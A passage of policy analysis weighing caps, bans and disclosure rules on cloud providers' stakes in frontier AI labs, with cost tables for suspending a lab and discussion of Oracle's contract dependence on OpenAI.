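Limits on information sharing need more care, because a blanket ban could stop a provider's security researchers from testing a new model. Labs do have good reason to keep some information from a competitor. FTC staff found that one provider saw weekly revenue trends for its partner lab, and that another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure would need. At least one planned to train its own models on a partner's output. A better rule would let safety information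 reach the provider's compliance team but not the people who build and sell rival products.

### Caps and bans

A cap on ownership would reduce the largest cost in the earlier example, in which Microsoft suspends OpenAI for a month and OpenAI's value falls by 10%. In the table, only the size of Microsoft's stake varies.

| Microsoft's stake | Loss on the stake | Total cost of suspending | Penalty needed at a 50% chance of being caught |
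|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $31.3bn | $32.9bn | $66bn |
| 10% | $12.5bn | $14.2bn | $28bn |
| 5% | $6.3bn | $7.9bn | $16bn |
| None | $0 | $1.7bn | $3bn |

A 5% cap would remove about three-quarters of the cost. The cap would have to count convertible notes, options like the one Google has on Anthropic's shares, and any other right whose value rises with the lab's. Otherwise, companies would replace shares with something similar. Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI's sales would need a separate rule, because selling the shares wouldn't end it.

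A complete ban on cloud companies owning shares in frontier AI labs would follow the rule for auditors, who can't own shares in the companies they check. At recent valuations, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are worth about $590 billion together. Selling that much quickly would push the price down, so a government would have to allow several years or apply the ban only to new investments.

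A ban on cloud companies holding shares in their customers would not cover the closest tie, Google's full ownership of Gemini. The ban might therefore help Google, which could keep funding its own lab while Microsoft and Amazon had to sell their stakes in other labs.

Ownership stakes can also encourage enforcement. In the earlier example where a suspension barely lowers OpenAI's value, the suspension is worthwhile for Microsoft only because it owns shares. Without a stake, Microsoft would act only if it faced a fine for not doing so.

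### Oracle has no stake and still depends on OpenAI

If cloud companies sold their shares in AI labs, their contracts would still give them a financial interest in the labs, as Oracle's does in OpenAI. Oracle has no known stake in OpenAI itself, although the CMA lists it among the first funders of Stargate, a venture set up to build data centres for OpenAI. Its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion over what press reports say is roughly five years, or about $60 billion a year.

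Oracle's total revenue was $57.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025, before most of that capacity existed. If the rest of its business stayed that size, OpenAI would supply about half of Oracle's revenue once the contract was running in full. OpenAI supplied 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September 2026 quarter.

A one-month suspension would then cost Oracle $5 billion in rent. Its expenses would barely fall, so most of that would come out of profit. Oracle's net income for all of fiscal 2025 was $12.4 billion. Microsoft would lose more because of its shares but could absorb the loss far more easily.

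A cloud provider that lost a lab's business could limit its losses by finding another customer. One provider wrote in an internal document, which the FTC obtained, that it could resell or use the machines it built for its partner if the partner couldn't pay. That is plausible for a few hundred megawatts during a shortage, but Oracle would have to replace a customer as large as its whole previous business.

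Separation works well for Microsoft, where the stake accounts for 95% of the estimated cost, but it does nothing for Oracle. Lee's disclosure rule could also miss Oracle, unless the SEC counted Oracle's interest in Stargate. A better rule would require providers to report every lab that supplies a large share of their revenue, even if they own no part of the lab. The most useful protection for Oracle might be a contract clause requiring OpenAI to keep paying rent during a justified suspension, provided OpenAI had the cash.

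### What separation would cost

Frontier labs need enormous amounts of money, and cloud companies have supplied some of it when few others would. One company in the FTC study believed that only a handful of developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for those developers to get enough computing power.

This objection is weaker for today's leading labs than it was in 2023. Amazon's $18 billion is about 13% of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised, and OpenAI has found plenty of other investors. A ban would hurt a new lab much more. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with cloud companies' money, and a rule that denied new labs the same funding would protect them from competition.

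In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a case over Google's search monopoly, asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's backing would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked only for advance notice of new investments.

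The effect of a sale would also depend on who bought the stake. Microsoft could lose other customers after an AI disaster, whereas a hedge fund might care only about the share price. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic would generally gain votes when sold to an outsider, so forced sales could turn 28% of the company from non-voting into voting shares. The co-founders would keep their majority on general matters, but Anthropic's managers would have more shareholders to satisfy.

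The last drawback of limiting ownership is that a provider could lose some of its access to the lab. It would still have its usage records without owning shares, and Jing points out that it can also learn about training schedules and research priorities by running the machines. Other kinds of access come from a closer partnership. FTC staff found engineers from one company working inside another, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

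An engineer in that position might notice a skipped safety test that couldn't be detected from electricity use. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 while Amazon was Anthropic's investor, host and reseller. They might have found it as ordinary customers, because the model was public, but ordinary customers couldn't have tested an unreleased model. If a government made providers sell their shares, it would need to keep that access open by other means, for example by requiring labs to let outside security teams test their models before release.
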